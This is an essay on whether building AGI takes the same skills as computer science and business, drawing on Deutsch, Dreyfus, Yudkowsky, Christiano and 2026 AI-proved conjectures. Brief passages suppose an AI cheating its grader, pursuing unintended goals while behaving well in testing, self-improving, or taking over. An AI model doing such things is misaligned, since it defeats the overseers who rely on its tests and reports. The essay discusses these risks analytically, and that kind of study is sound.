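# Whether Building Artificial General Intelligence Takes the Same Skills as Computer Science and Business

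## The question and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do. Several companies are trying to build it, and people disagree about what abilities that takes. Some hold the distinct-thinking view, that building AGI takes a kind or level of thinking that ordinary success in computing or business neither requires nor demonstrates. The physicist David Deutsch and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have both argued for versions of this view. Others hold the same-skill view, that AGI is a hard computer-science problem and will be solved by the same skills as other hard problems in computing, provided somebody has the business skill to fund the work. Greg Brockman, president of the AI company OpenAI, comes close to this view when he ranks great engineers equal to great researchers. The answer affects whom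 a laboratory should hire and how much weight a successful programmer's or founder's opinion about AGI deserves.

In the early 2010s, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, briefly debated this question. One, a programmer, did not see "a very strong connection" between programming ability and the potential for building an AGI. Another replied with the example of Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011. Watson ran each question through more than 100 algorithms, which generated many candidate answers at once. Hundreds more searched for evidence for and against each candidate and scored it, all within about three seconds. If the best score was too low, Watson did not buzz. The reply asked how a few insights reached by contemplation could be enough for AGI if a machine that only plays a quiz needed a company like IBM.

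The programmer was not persuaded, and considered Watson a poor guide to AGI because it was an impressive statistical application with nothing conceptually new in it. In the programmer's view, the hard part would be understanding the nature of intelligence, devising the right algorithms and proving their important properties. Mathematicians would help with that. Programmers might have no separate job, because the work would happen inside "some kind of proof environment".

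Much of this dispute is about words. The programmer who doubted the value of programming still wanted people who could design algorithms and prove theorems about them, and most universities teach both skills in the computer science department.

### What AGI means, and whether it exists yet

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 wrote of systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can work wherever people would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined the term independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. People have since proposed many definitions, with different requirements.

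- Some count jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a definition common in expert surveys, under which a system qualifies if it can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.
- Some count mental abilities. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, ask for the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and give ten abilities equal weight. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are now old.
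- Some grade by degrees. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes it, separates how well a system performs from how widely, treats autonomy as a third dimension, and runs from "emerging" to "superhuman" with no single finishing line.
- Some measure learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

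The best systems of late 2026 are close by the last of these measures, at least inside the test. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, and it must work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. In the second setup, it also used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures probably come from the setup that preserves reasoning, since the same list gives GPT-6 99.95%. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed-ended and deterministic.

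A looser standard leads to a similar conclusion. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether an AI is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer, and answers "almost". Mollick teaches entrepreneurship, and the business plan Fable wrote for him would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it. He stopped the trial before finding out whether Fable could run the business. Fable's first attempt at a website about a poetry course was accurate but joyless, and Fable did not detect the problem.

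Executives have gone further. Brockman said in September that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, but when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

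Researchers disagree too. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models because they were general, even though they were not very good. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

The people who built today's leading systems may or may not have built AGI. If Agüera y Arcas is right, their skills are direct evidence of what AGI takes. If Bach is right, their skills are evidence only of what progress so far has taken, and a defender of the distinct-thinking view can say that the missing part is the one that needs different thinking. That reply is fair the first time, but not if the definition of AGI changes each time a system meets it.

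The word "build" is also ambiguous, since it can mean building AGI at all or building it safely. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that a good working definition of AGI, tied to measurable performance, may allow progress without a full scientific theory of intelligence. Alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what people want it to, depends more on clear concepts and on knowing why a method works. Someone could therefore hold the same-skill view about building AGI and the distinct-thinking view about building it safely. People in the older LessWrong arguments often meant building AGI safely but did not always say so.

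### The skills in question

"Computer-science skill" covers at least four activities. Programming means writing code that behaves as intended and finding out why when it doesn't. Systems engineering means getting many machines and programs to run together quickly and reliably. Algorithm design and proof means inventing a procedure and showing that it must give the right answer or finish within a certain time. Experimental research means choosing experiments, running them, and interpreting ambiguous results correctly. Research taste, the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing, is mostly part of experimental research. Many people are very good at one of these activities and mediocre at the others.

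Programming might also matter for the habits it teaches. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *What are the prerequisites for grasping the truth* calls programming ability "definitely necessary", though probably not sufficient, for thinking well about AI risk, because a programmer who confuses two concepts soon sees the program fail. That is plausible, but other activities also expose confusion quickly. And researchers training a large model may wait weeks to learn that an idea was wrong, so part of their work lacks the quick feedback that is supposed to make programmers careful.

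Business skill can likewise be divided into raising money, hiring, organising people, choosing products and running a company. Some of these require more scientific knowledge than others. A founder can persuade investors without being able to follow a proof. Hiring good researchers is harder for someone outside the field, because they have to distinguish a promising research record from one that shows only a lot of activity.

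### Four claims about overlap

People who say that AGI takes "the same skills" as computer science may mean any of these:

- The skills are identical. A strong computer scientist could build AGI as things stand, with nothing more to learn.
- One contains the other. Building AGI takes everything a good computer scientist has, and something else besides. Nearly all successful builders would then be good computer scientists, while most good computer scientists would still fail.
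- One transfers to the other with retraining. A database engineer or a physicist could become a useful AI researcher after a year or two of study.
- Both draw on the same general ability. People who do well at one would tend to do well at the other, had they gone into it.

The claim about general ability is by far the easiest to defend and the least informative. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into narrow ones such as induction. Two occupations can share the broad abilities and differ in many of the narrow ones. Law and chemistry presumably do, and being a good lawyer doesn't qualify someone to answer questions about chemical reactions.

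Confusing these claims leads people to misread cases. If a physicist retrains and does excellent AI research, that is evidence that skills transfer between the fields, and perhaps that both draw on a shared general ability. It is also evidence that the fields don't require identical skills, since the physicist had to retrain. It doesn't support the idea that computer science in particular is the right preparation.

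### Level, kind and the size of the team

The skills could differ in kind, meaning that building AGI takes another ability altogether, or in level, meaning that it takes more of the same one. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, because when a field full of able people fails, they may lack some other ability or may not be able enough. On level, Yudkowsky's *Above-Average AI Scientists* argues that there are levels above even the best person in the world that nobody has reached, and that the best physicist in ancient Greece may have been unable to imagine a Newton.

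The two cases differ in whether ordinary rankings of ability predict progress towards AGI. If building AGI takes the same skills as computer science at a higher level, better computer scientists should get further than worse ones, and it makes sense to recruit medallists from mathematics and programming olympiads. Those medals should be of little use to a recruiter if building AGI takes different skills.

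We also need to settle who has to have the ability. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, another LessWrong post, asks why Yudkowsky seems to believe that a group as small as his own Machine Intelligence Research Institute could beat Google or the US Department of Defense to human-level AI. The belief makes sense if one person has to have the decisive idea. If the work can be divided, no single person needs every skill, but the organisation needs all of them and a way to combine them. A laboratory might also need three people who think in some unusual way and a thousand who do not, in which case one view would be true of the three and the other of the thousand.

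### How a model gets made

Nearly all of the leading systems are built with machine learning, in which developers write a program that learns its behaviour from data instead of writing the behaviour by hand. Watson's designers relied far more on separate, purpose-built parts.

Staff begin by collecting text, code, images and recordings for training data. They remove duplicates and junk, then choose a mixture of what remains. Most of this is programming on an unusually large scale. Choosing the mixture is experimental research, because nobody can tell by looking which one will produce the better model. The team has to train small models on several mixtures and compare them.

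A model's architecture is how it combines an input with its millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its parameters) to produce an output. Improving it can take very little code. For example, a shortcut that lets a signal skip a layer of the network takes one to three lines, and it made networks of more than about ten layers practical. Any competent programmer could have written those lines, but coming up with them required understanding why deep networks trained badly and running experiments to check that understanding.

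The main training run comes next. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of a text. The program scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece that came next, so a confident correct guess scores close to zero and a confident wrong one scores high. It then works backwards through the network, calculates how each parameter affected the score, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered it. A large run repeats this across thousands of chips for weeks or months. Systems engineers keep the run going when chips fail, connections get congested or numbers overflow. Researchers decide how big to make the model by extrapolating from smaller ones. Executives have to find the money first, so scaling, the policy of training larger models on more data with more computing power, is a business decision as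 well as a technical one.

Further training turns a text predictor into a system that answers questions and carries out tasks. The team trains the model on examples of good work. It also gives the model problems, grades the attempts, and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Writing a grader that the model can't satisfy by cheating takes research skill and a willingness to doubt high scores. Deciding which tasks customers care about takes product judgment.

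Evaluation is the step furthest from ordinary programming. Burnell and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private, because a model that has already seen the solutions can score well without having the ability being tested. They also warn that a test meant to isolate reasoning may measure something else. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games with different software around the model. Experimental psychologists worry about the same kinds of problems, and the DeepMind team takes its ten faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Formal proof plays a small part in each of these steps, though the programmer on LessWrong expected it to be central.

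### What each kind of evidence can show

If the same-skill view is right, people with conventional strengths in computing and enough money should keep getting closer to AGI, under a definition fixed beforehand, and the stronger ones should get further. If the distinct-thinking view is right, such people should get stuck despite their money and talent, until someone who thinks differently gets past the obstacle. Five kinds of evidence bear on this, and each has a weakness.

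- Histories of inventions record who made earlier breakthroughs, and whether theory came before the working machine or after it. They say more about winners than about the equally gifted people who failed, and a writer can pick the invention that suits the argument.
- Studies of problem solvers can compare successes with failures, and can test whether training in one field helps in another. But most use problems that somebody has already solved, and people who might build AGI are too few and too unusual to make a good sample.
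- The backgrounds of people at AI laboratories reveal which skills were present when today's systems appeared. They cannot show that those skills were necessary. A laboratory whose founders hold the same-skill view will hire computer scientists, and nobody sees what the rejected philosophers would have done.
- The record of companies that set out to build AGI can show whether money and management made a difference between groups with similar science. There are few such companies, and the causes run in both directions, since good researchers attract money and money attracts good researchers.
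- Experiments with AI systems allow something that human careers do not: a researcher can take a system that codes extremely well and check whether skill at research came along with it. Abilities may fit together differently in machines, though. A person with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, whereas Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language models have no clean separation between the two. A gap between coding and research in a model is therefore a reason to look for the same gap in people, and weak evidence that they have it.

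## The argument that AGI needs a different kind of thinking

People who argue that AGI needs a different kind of thinking disagree about which kind is missing. Deutsch says it is philosophy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and the computer scientist Philip Agre blamed habits that come with technical training, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel puts more weight on temperament. In his early writing, Yudkowsky called for a precise theory and for people of rare ability to find it. These arguments share few premises, so an objection that defeats one may not defeat another.

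### Deutsch's case for philosophy

Deutsch made his argument in a 2012 essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form. He starts from the universality of computation, the principle that a general-purpose computer with the right program and enough time and memory can imitate anything the laws of physics make a physical object do, in as much detail as anyone likes. A brain is a physical object, so some program can do what a brain does, and AGI is therefore possible.

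The philosopher John Searle objects that people once compared the mind to steam engines and telegraph systems, and that the computer may be only the latest metaphor. Deutsch answers that universality isn't a metaphor because it follows from known physics. Other critics suggest that brains rely on quantum effects that ordinary computers lack, which Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, finds implausible. A bigger difficulty is the condition "enough time and memory", because a program can exist in principle and still be too slow for any machine people could build. But an engineer who thinks AGI is a matter of hard work and money relies on this premise as much as Deutsch does, so it doesn't separate the two camps.

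Deutsch then says the program would have to create new explanations, the ability that in his view separates people from everything else we know of. He thinks people do this by conjecture and criticism, guessing at an answer and then looking for what is wrong with it. He takes this account from the philosopher Karl Popper, who denied that anyone gets theories by generalising from repeated observations. Deutsch says apes can copy a useful behaviour without understanding what it is for. In a 2025 interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, he contrasts mental arithmetic, which he calls mindless because the goal is fixed, with gardening, in which people keep revising their idea of what the garden should be.

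This is a stricter requirement than most definitions of AGI, which are based on how well a system does certain jobs or tests. It is also harder to tell whether a system meets it. Deutsch believes that early humans had the ability for hundreds of thousands of years but used it almost entirely to work out what other people were doing and why, and only very occasionally to improve something like a campfire. If a species can have the ability for that long with so few visible results, then a lack of new explanations is poor evidence that a person or a program can't create them.

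The step from here to philosophy depends on Deutsch's (2012) claim in *Creative blocks*, the full version of the essay, that the ability to create new explanations "cannot be specified" in the way that other attributes of programs can. A programmer writing a temperature converter knows which output should follow from each input and can check the program against that. For a program meant to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, a list of acceptable outputs would be useless, because whoever wrote the list would already have created the explanations. The programmer needs to know what process creates explanations, and according to Deutsch nobody knows that.

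But a specification can be a test instead of a list. A physicist who can't explain dark matter can still say what a good explanation must do, such as agree with the measured motions of galaxies, and use that to reject most bad candidates. A program could generate hypotheses and run them through the test. Deutsch's defenders reply that there are far too many possible hypotheses to try, and that calling creativity "search" doesn't explain how it works. They are right about blind search, but they leave open whether a program could learn from experience which candidates are worth trying. Machine learning works roughly this way. Developers specify how to score an output and leave training to find a process that scores well, which they may not understand even afterwards.

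Deutsch also rejects the idea that an AGI is a machine for turning experiences, rewards and punishments into ideas, which he compares to trying to cure infectious diseases by balancing the bodily humours. His best-known example against learning from repetition is the calendar. He had seen years beginning with 19 on thousands of days, but he was not surprised when one began with 20. The example works against a learner that has seen only the first two digits of the year, but one that has also seen people count, as Deutsch had, would expect 2000 to follow 1999.

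Deutsch concludes that developing AGI is "a matter of philosophy, not computer science or neurophysiology", and that without Popper's theory of knowledge nobody can even begin to guess what an AGI program must do. He thinks clearing away the misconceptions would only make it possible to look for the answer. The answer might be a single idea, though "one of the best ideas ever", which he infers partly from the small genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees. His conclusion also assumes that people cannot build, by trial and error, something whose workings they couldn't have explained beforehand. Deutsch asserts this more than he argues for it, and recent events bear on it more directly than on his other premises.

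### The proofs of 2026 as a test

In 2012 Deutsch wrote that AGI research had made no progress in sixty years. Developers have since trained AI systems on experience and rewards, the method he called futile, and in the autumn of 2026 those systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had worked on it for about six weeks with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), the release consisted of roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and included no ordinary paper. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture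 from 1979 that, roughly, some algebraic formulas that are easy to define take an enormous number of additions and multiplications to compute. AI systems have also done more than confirm what mathematicians had already guessed. In May, according to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years.

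The developers trained models to predict text and then rewarded them for solving problems, without starting from a theory of how people create explanations. The models still came up with ideas that nobody had given them. In the Riemann case, Alpöge chose the approach of carrying over an argument from a simpler setting. Claude then found steps that astonished him and, near the end, got well ahead of him.

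Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, describes a similar case from October, when OpenAI released 372 mathematical results on one day. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is very hard to find even slightly better approximate answers than we can already get. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper "horribly written" and many of its citations irrelevant, but she also found that the proof rested on a bizarre new code, unlike those specialists had been using. If an unfamiliar construction counts as a conjecture and a failed check counts as criticism, the system did something close to what Popper described, and it learned to do so from rewards.

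The proofs count most against the claim about specifications. Nobody could have listed the acceptable proofs of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but no list was needed, because a precise statement of the theorem and a program that checks proofs were enough.

A defender of Deutsch can fairly say that mathematics is unusual, because the program Lean can check whether a proof is correct and no program can do the same for an explanation of dark matter. Physics work from the same month supports this. VentureBeat reports that the Stanford physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works for OpenAI, wrote an 83-page paper on quantum gravity with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes). Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, judges that the paper "doesn't even come close" to a quantum theory of gravity. He thinks it sidesteps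 or assumes away the problems that stalled the original version of its approach in the 1980s. He still thinks AI will probably get to quantum gravity in time.

Another defence is that a proof nobody understands explains nothing. De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians want proofs they can share, follow and learn from, and that the AI proofs have so far not given them this. Aaronson agrees about the facts, writing that people had understood almost none of the October proofs at the time. De Toffoli and Duede seem right about what mathematicians value, but their argument is weaker support for Deutsch, because people's failure to follow a proof doesn't show that the system had no explanation to give. When Moshkovitz asked Astra what a central part of the proof was supposed to achieve, it gave her a reasonable answer by combining claims scattered across the paper. The Riemann proof has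 also become easier to study, because Luke Sernau and collaborators cut it to about 76,000 lines and readable accounts have begun to appear.

Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to look back on November as when they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Frank (2026), in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, calls the earlier results an achievement, "full stop", but points out that people gave the systems the problems and the history of earlier attempts on them. Frank's point is more useful here because Deutsch's most recent statements are about who chooses the problem.

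In 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch said this would convince him. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes his reasoning that we know people are general intelligences by "telling their story", and that human thinking is primarily a matter of choosing motivations. This reply and the Sana interview both came before the 2026 proofs. The proofs do not pass Altman's test, though, because Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for no reason of its own, but because Alpöge was working on it, as he had planned to since his student days.

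The test is hard to reconcile with what Deutsch says elsewhere. He told Sana that the sign of AGI "wouldn't be in the machine" but would be a book or paper explaining what general intelligence is and which property a program needs to have it. He likes language models and thinks they may have doubled his writing speed, but he sees them as heading in "almost the opposite" direction from AGI. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* records the same view from one of Deutsch's talks: "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." His reason is that an ordinary program is good if it does what its makers require, whereas a person can reject what other people require. This view is coherent, but if a later model passed Altman's test before anybody published the theory, Deutsch would have to accept, by a test he has endorsed, that people had built an AGI without doing the philosophy first.

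So the claim that training on rewards can't produce new ideas is wrong. The claim that an AGI must choose its own problems could still be right, but developers may be able to train a system to pose good problems. Deutsch gives no strong reason to think that only a philosophical breakthrough could produce such a system.

### Technical training as an obstacle

Dreyfus thought that early AI researchers had adopted a bad philosophy without noticing. He made the case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, and at greater length in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). In those years researchers mostly wrote programs that applied explicit rules to symbols that stood for facts about the world. This approach works only if intelligence consists of following rules and the world divides neatly into separate facts that a program can store.

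Dreyfus argued that a skilled driver or chess player sees what matters in a situation without consulting a rule. He also argued that rules need interpreting. A rule about when to brake applies only in certain circumstances, and a second rule to pick out those circumstances would have exceptions of its own. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and a lifetime of practice, which make some things stand out as relevant before they start to reason deliberately. Dreyfus thought someone trained in logic and programming would tend to miss this and respond to each failure by adding more rules.

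One objection is that a machine doesn't have to do a task the way people do it. Dreyfus had been scornful about chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one, Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt had written at MIT. Mac Hack beat him without any of the intuition he attributed to strong players. His criticism has lasted better outside chess. Programs built from handwritten rules never acquired much common sense, and the systems that eventually handled ordinary language learned from examples rather than from knowledge people had written down.

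But the change to machine learning came largely from people who could program and do mathematics, and who built on neural network research that began before Dreyfus wrote his report. If training in logic and programming made people unable to see past rules, the change should have had to come from outsiders. Dreyfus later thought that neural networks deserved a chance, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like a human body and human needs. His argument gave good reasons to abandon one method, but much weaker reasons to think that engineers wouldn't find another.

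Agre took his doctorate at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the 1980s. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he recalls arriving there knowing little except mathematics and computers. When he became dissatisfied with AI and tried to read philosophy and social theory, he couldn't make sense of them because he was reading every text as a specification for a machine.

Agre traced part of the trouble to vocabulary. AI researchers gave ordinary words such as "planning" formal definitions but kept using them in their loose, everyday senses too. Formally, a plan was something like a computer program that an agent constructs and then executes. The loose sense covered almost anything a person does on purpose, so researchers could describe any behaviour as planning, which made it hard to state the idea that people might act sensibly without constructing plans. Training taught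 students to make vague ideas precise enough to program, but not to ask whether they had started with the right idea.

Agre responded by writing a program with his fellow student David Chapman. He had studied everyday routines closely and concluded that people mostly improvise, using whatever is in front of them. The program, Pengi, played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. It picked out the things that mattered to its next move, such as the bee chasing the penguin, and reacted to them without building a plan or keeping a detailed model of the whole board.

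Agre's evidence is mainly his own experience, and other students may have found Heidegger easier to read. A sceptic can add that today's leading systems don't descend from Pengi. His essay also supports a milder conclusion than Deutsch's. Agre wanted people to do technical work while also criticising its assumptions, and he had to be a capable programmer to show that his alternative worked. This fits the claim that building AGI takes all the skills of a good computer scientist and something more.

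Goertzel thinks temperament sets AGI researchers apart. In Big Think's *Artificial general intelligence*, he describes a cousin who programs games and needs to see a character do something cool every day. AGI research can go six months before anything interesting happens, so Goertzel tends to give people like his cousin work in data analysis, where each new set of data brings a quick result and a happy customer. He explains the different kinds of work to people and mostly lets them choose.

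Goertzel also thinks clever tricks are enough for low-level questions about algorithms and software design. But he says people solve deeper questions, such as how perception and reasoning should work together, in the shower or while walking the dog, after keeping a problem in mind for weeks or even decades. He reports this habit in everyone he knows who is making real progress on AGI.

The argument is weak where it relies on "real headway", because Goertzel decides who is making it, and no leading system of 2026 came out of his own projects. Mathematicians, theoretical physicists and computer scientists who work on hard problems often have this sort of patience too. It distinguishes them from programmers who like quick results, but that is a difference within computing. One of his examples of a deep question has also had a fairly simple answer. He asks how a system that knows one language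 could use that knowledge to learn another. Developers trained large models on text in many languages at once, and the models began to apply what they had learned in one language to others, although nobody had first worked out how they should.

### A precise theory and people able to find it

In 2008 Yudkowsky made a ruder and less philosophical argument. *Above-Average AI Scientists* describes lunch at an early AGI conference with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a major corporation. The man was a creationist, though he had better credentials than Yudkowsky, more experience, plenty of computing power and probably at least three times the salary. Yudkowsky concluded that people can start AGI projects without passing any test, and that someone who is wrong about where natural intelligence came from can't know enough about thinking to build artificial intelligence.

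He complained that nearly everyone in the field was rushing to write code when they should have been looking for a theory precise enough to allow stable self-improvement. A self-improving AI may rewrite itself many times, and its designers need to know that it will still pursue the same goals at the end. Writing code first works well in most of computing, where a programmer can fix a mistake after seeing it.

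Yudkowsky then argues that a selection effect kept the best people out of AGI. In the early days, someone like John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, would take on the whole problem because nobody knew how hard it was. McCarthy eventually realised that he couldn't solve it. By 2008, somebody as able as Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, knew what he could and couldn't do, and made his name in mainstream AI. That left AGI to people who didn't see the difficulty. Yudkowsky rated the typical person at an AGI conference above the average scientist in mainstream AI, but well below Norvig or McCarthy. He allowed some exceptions, including the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.

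The selection effect is plausible for 2008, when AGI had little money or prestige, but it is weak evidence for a different kind of thinking. Yudkowsky judged people from their conversation and their websites, and said that only somebody at a high enough level could make the comparison, so nobody else can check it. The comparison also weakens the case for a distinct kind of thinking, because Norvig and McCarthy were outstanding by the ordinary standards of computer science. If the field's trouble was a shortage of people like them, AGI needed more of an ability that computing already recognised. Yudkowsky himself warned that a breakthrough might "repopulate" the field with minds of Norvig's class, and that nobody should judge later researchers by the ones he had met.

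Yudkowsky gave another reason for small groups in a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* quotes at length. He said we know that building a star is difficult because it would require collecting an enormous amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind seems difficult because we are confused about it, and nobody can say how much work will remain once we no longer are. So he wanted very bright researchers who were free to explore and didn't have to report progress within two years to please whoever approved the grant. He thought more staff and more computers wouldn't help much. Large computers turned out to help a great deal, but it is possible to make progress on a confusing problem without becoming less confused about it, as Yudkowsky had already acknowledged.

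Near the end of the 2008 essay he says that ordinary AGI researchers are individually harmless and that only "the mob of them" is dangerous, because they can learn from one another's partial successes and accumulate tricks. Natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight, by accumulating lucky successes. A crowd of engineers is much cleverer than natural selection, so it might produce an AI too, with "around the same degree of precise control". One reader of the essay made a similar but more cheerful forecast that AGI would probably come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google search, and that Google would need no precise theory to make them.

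With this concession, Yudkowsky no longer claims that only exceptional people with a precise theory can build an AGI. His view is also hard to refute by pointing to the success of the large laboratories, since he had said in advance that a crowd might succeed. His remaining claim is about control. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, yet it produced people who use contraception. Likewise, an AI that a crowd builds by accumulating tricks could be very capable and have goals its makers never intended.

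Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew the contrast more sharply in a 2013 comment on *Lone Genius Bias*. He thought the easiest path to AGI was probably to put many people and a lot of computing power to work on the problem until a "Kludge AI" happened to start improving itself. He thought China, the US National Security Agency, Google or Goldman Sachs might do this within about 35 years without any deep philosophical insight, since evolution had produced general intelligence with specialised modules, some very general learning algorithms and a lot of computing power. He considered such an AI very unlikely to be friendly to people.

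Muehlhauser's one hope, which he credited to Deutsch, was that a small group might use philosophical insight to build AGI before others built it as a kludge. He argued that first-rate philosophical skill is extremely rare, that few computer scientists are encouraged to develop it, and that big organisations don't recruit for it, partly because they don't know what it looks like. He thought MIRI and its allies might therefore attract a surprisingly large share of the best mathematician-philosophers. Chris Hallquist, who wrote the post and thinks people give lone geniuses too much credit, agreed with him about the big organisations.

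Muehlhauser clearly states the view that AGI needs a different kind of thinking, yet he expected the other side's method to work. His forecast has held up well so far. Large companies did use general learning algorithms and enormous computing power, and nobody overtook them through philosophy. If anything, he overestimated how long useful results would take. His remark that employers can't recognise philosophical skill is a problem for his own side too, because MIRI had no agreed way to recognise it either.

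In 2025, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain for clues about AGI and its safety, revived the argument that a few researchers could beat companies with thousands of engineers to AGI. He expects AGI to come from an undiscovered method, closer to the learning algorithms of the human brain than to a language model, and believes its core is fairly simple. Once somebody has a version that does anything impressive, he thinks reaching superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything, might take 30 person-years of research or less. Training might also need surprisingly little computing power.

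Byrnes illustrated how far language models had to go by pointing out that no AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue by itself. One reader called this an insane standard because almost no human could meet it. Byrnes explained that he meant it as an example of the remaining room for improvement, not as a definition. AI systems have improved greatly since then, which weakens his example but doesn't rule out the simpler method he describes. Nobody has yet built anything that way, though, so his small group remains a forecast. It is also unclear whether its members would need an unusual kind of mind. They would need to know neuroscience and machine learning and be willing to work on something most of their colleagues ignore.

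### Any AGI, or one that people understand

Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser allow that a crowd could build some kind of AGI, so their case for different thinking rests on alignment. An engineer can often tell whether a system is capable by trying it out. It is harder to tell whether the system has the goals its makers wanted, since a system with other goals might behave well throughout testing.

Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction in his response to the Riemann proof. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that the methods should generalise to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. He no longer writes as if capable AI must wait for a precise theory.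 He worries that the methods work where people can check the answer, and that nobody can check alignment in the same way.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky applied this to hiring. He argued that funders can't pay proven geniuses from other fields five million dollars apiece and expect great alignment work in return. Such geniuses earned their reputations in fields where people can soon tell which results are good, and they may do much worse without that feedback. Some also chose fields where their talent would show over fields that needed it more. These hires probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay, and neither they nor their funders could tell good alignment work from bad. He made an exception for very talented people, especially in their twenties, who are interested in the problem and have done the reading, because he thought they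 had a better chance than a random person.

The point about feedback is the strongest of these. A chess player or a competitive programmer finds out about mistakes within hours, and may never have had to develop the judgment needed in a field where feedback is slower and vaguer. Yet mathematicians and theoretical physicists sometimes work for years before they learn whether an idea was any good, so the argument doesn't apply to everyone with a proven record. The exception for talented young people is also large, since it includes many of the people AI laboratories and graduate schools compete to recruit.

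Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, replied that month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). In his own case, proven ability in other fields did transfer, after a good deal of further study. Muehlhauser had cited him in 2013 as an example of someone drawn into the field by technical problems. Christiano had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before he was 20. He became interested in AI risk through a puzzle about using cryptography to confine an AI, then spent more than 200 hours talking to the researcher Carl Shulman and, in Muehlhauser's opinion, became one of the most useful strategists in the field.

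Christiano agreed with much of *AGI Ruin*, including the point that people may have to get alignment right the first time with a system powerful enough to take over. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly moved from this to a different claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from weaker systems.

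Christiano also rejected a test of ability that Yudkowsky had proposed. Yudkowsky had said that nobody else had written a list of dangers like his unprompted, and took this as a sign that others couldn't do the core work. Christiano answered that the list mostly collected points people had already made, and that its choice of topics reflected Yudkowsky's own interests. He said other researchers hadn't written it because they had other priorities, and that some were making more careful arguments elsewhere.

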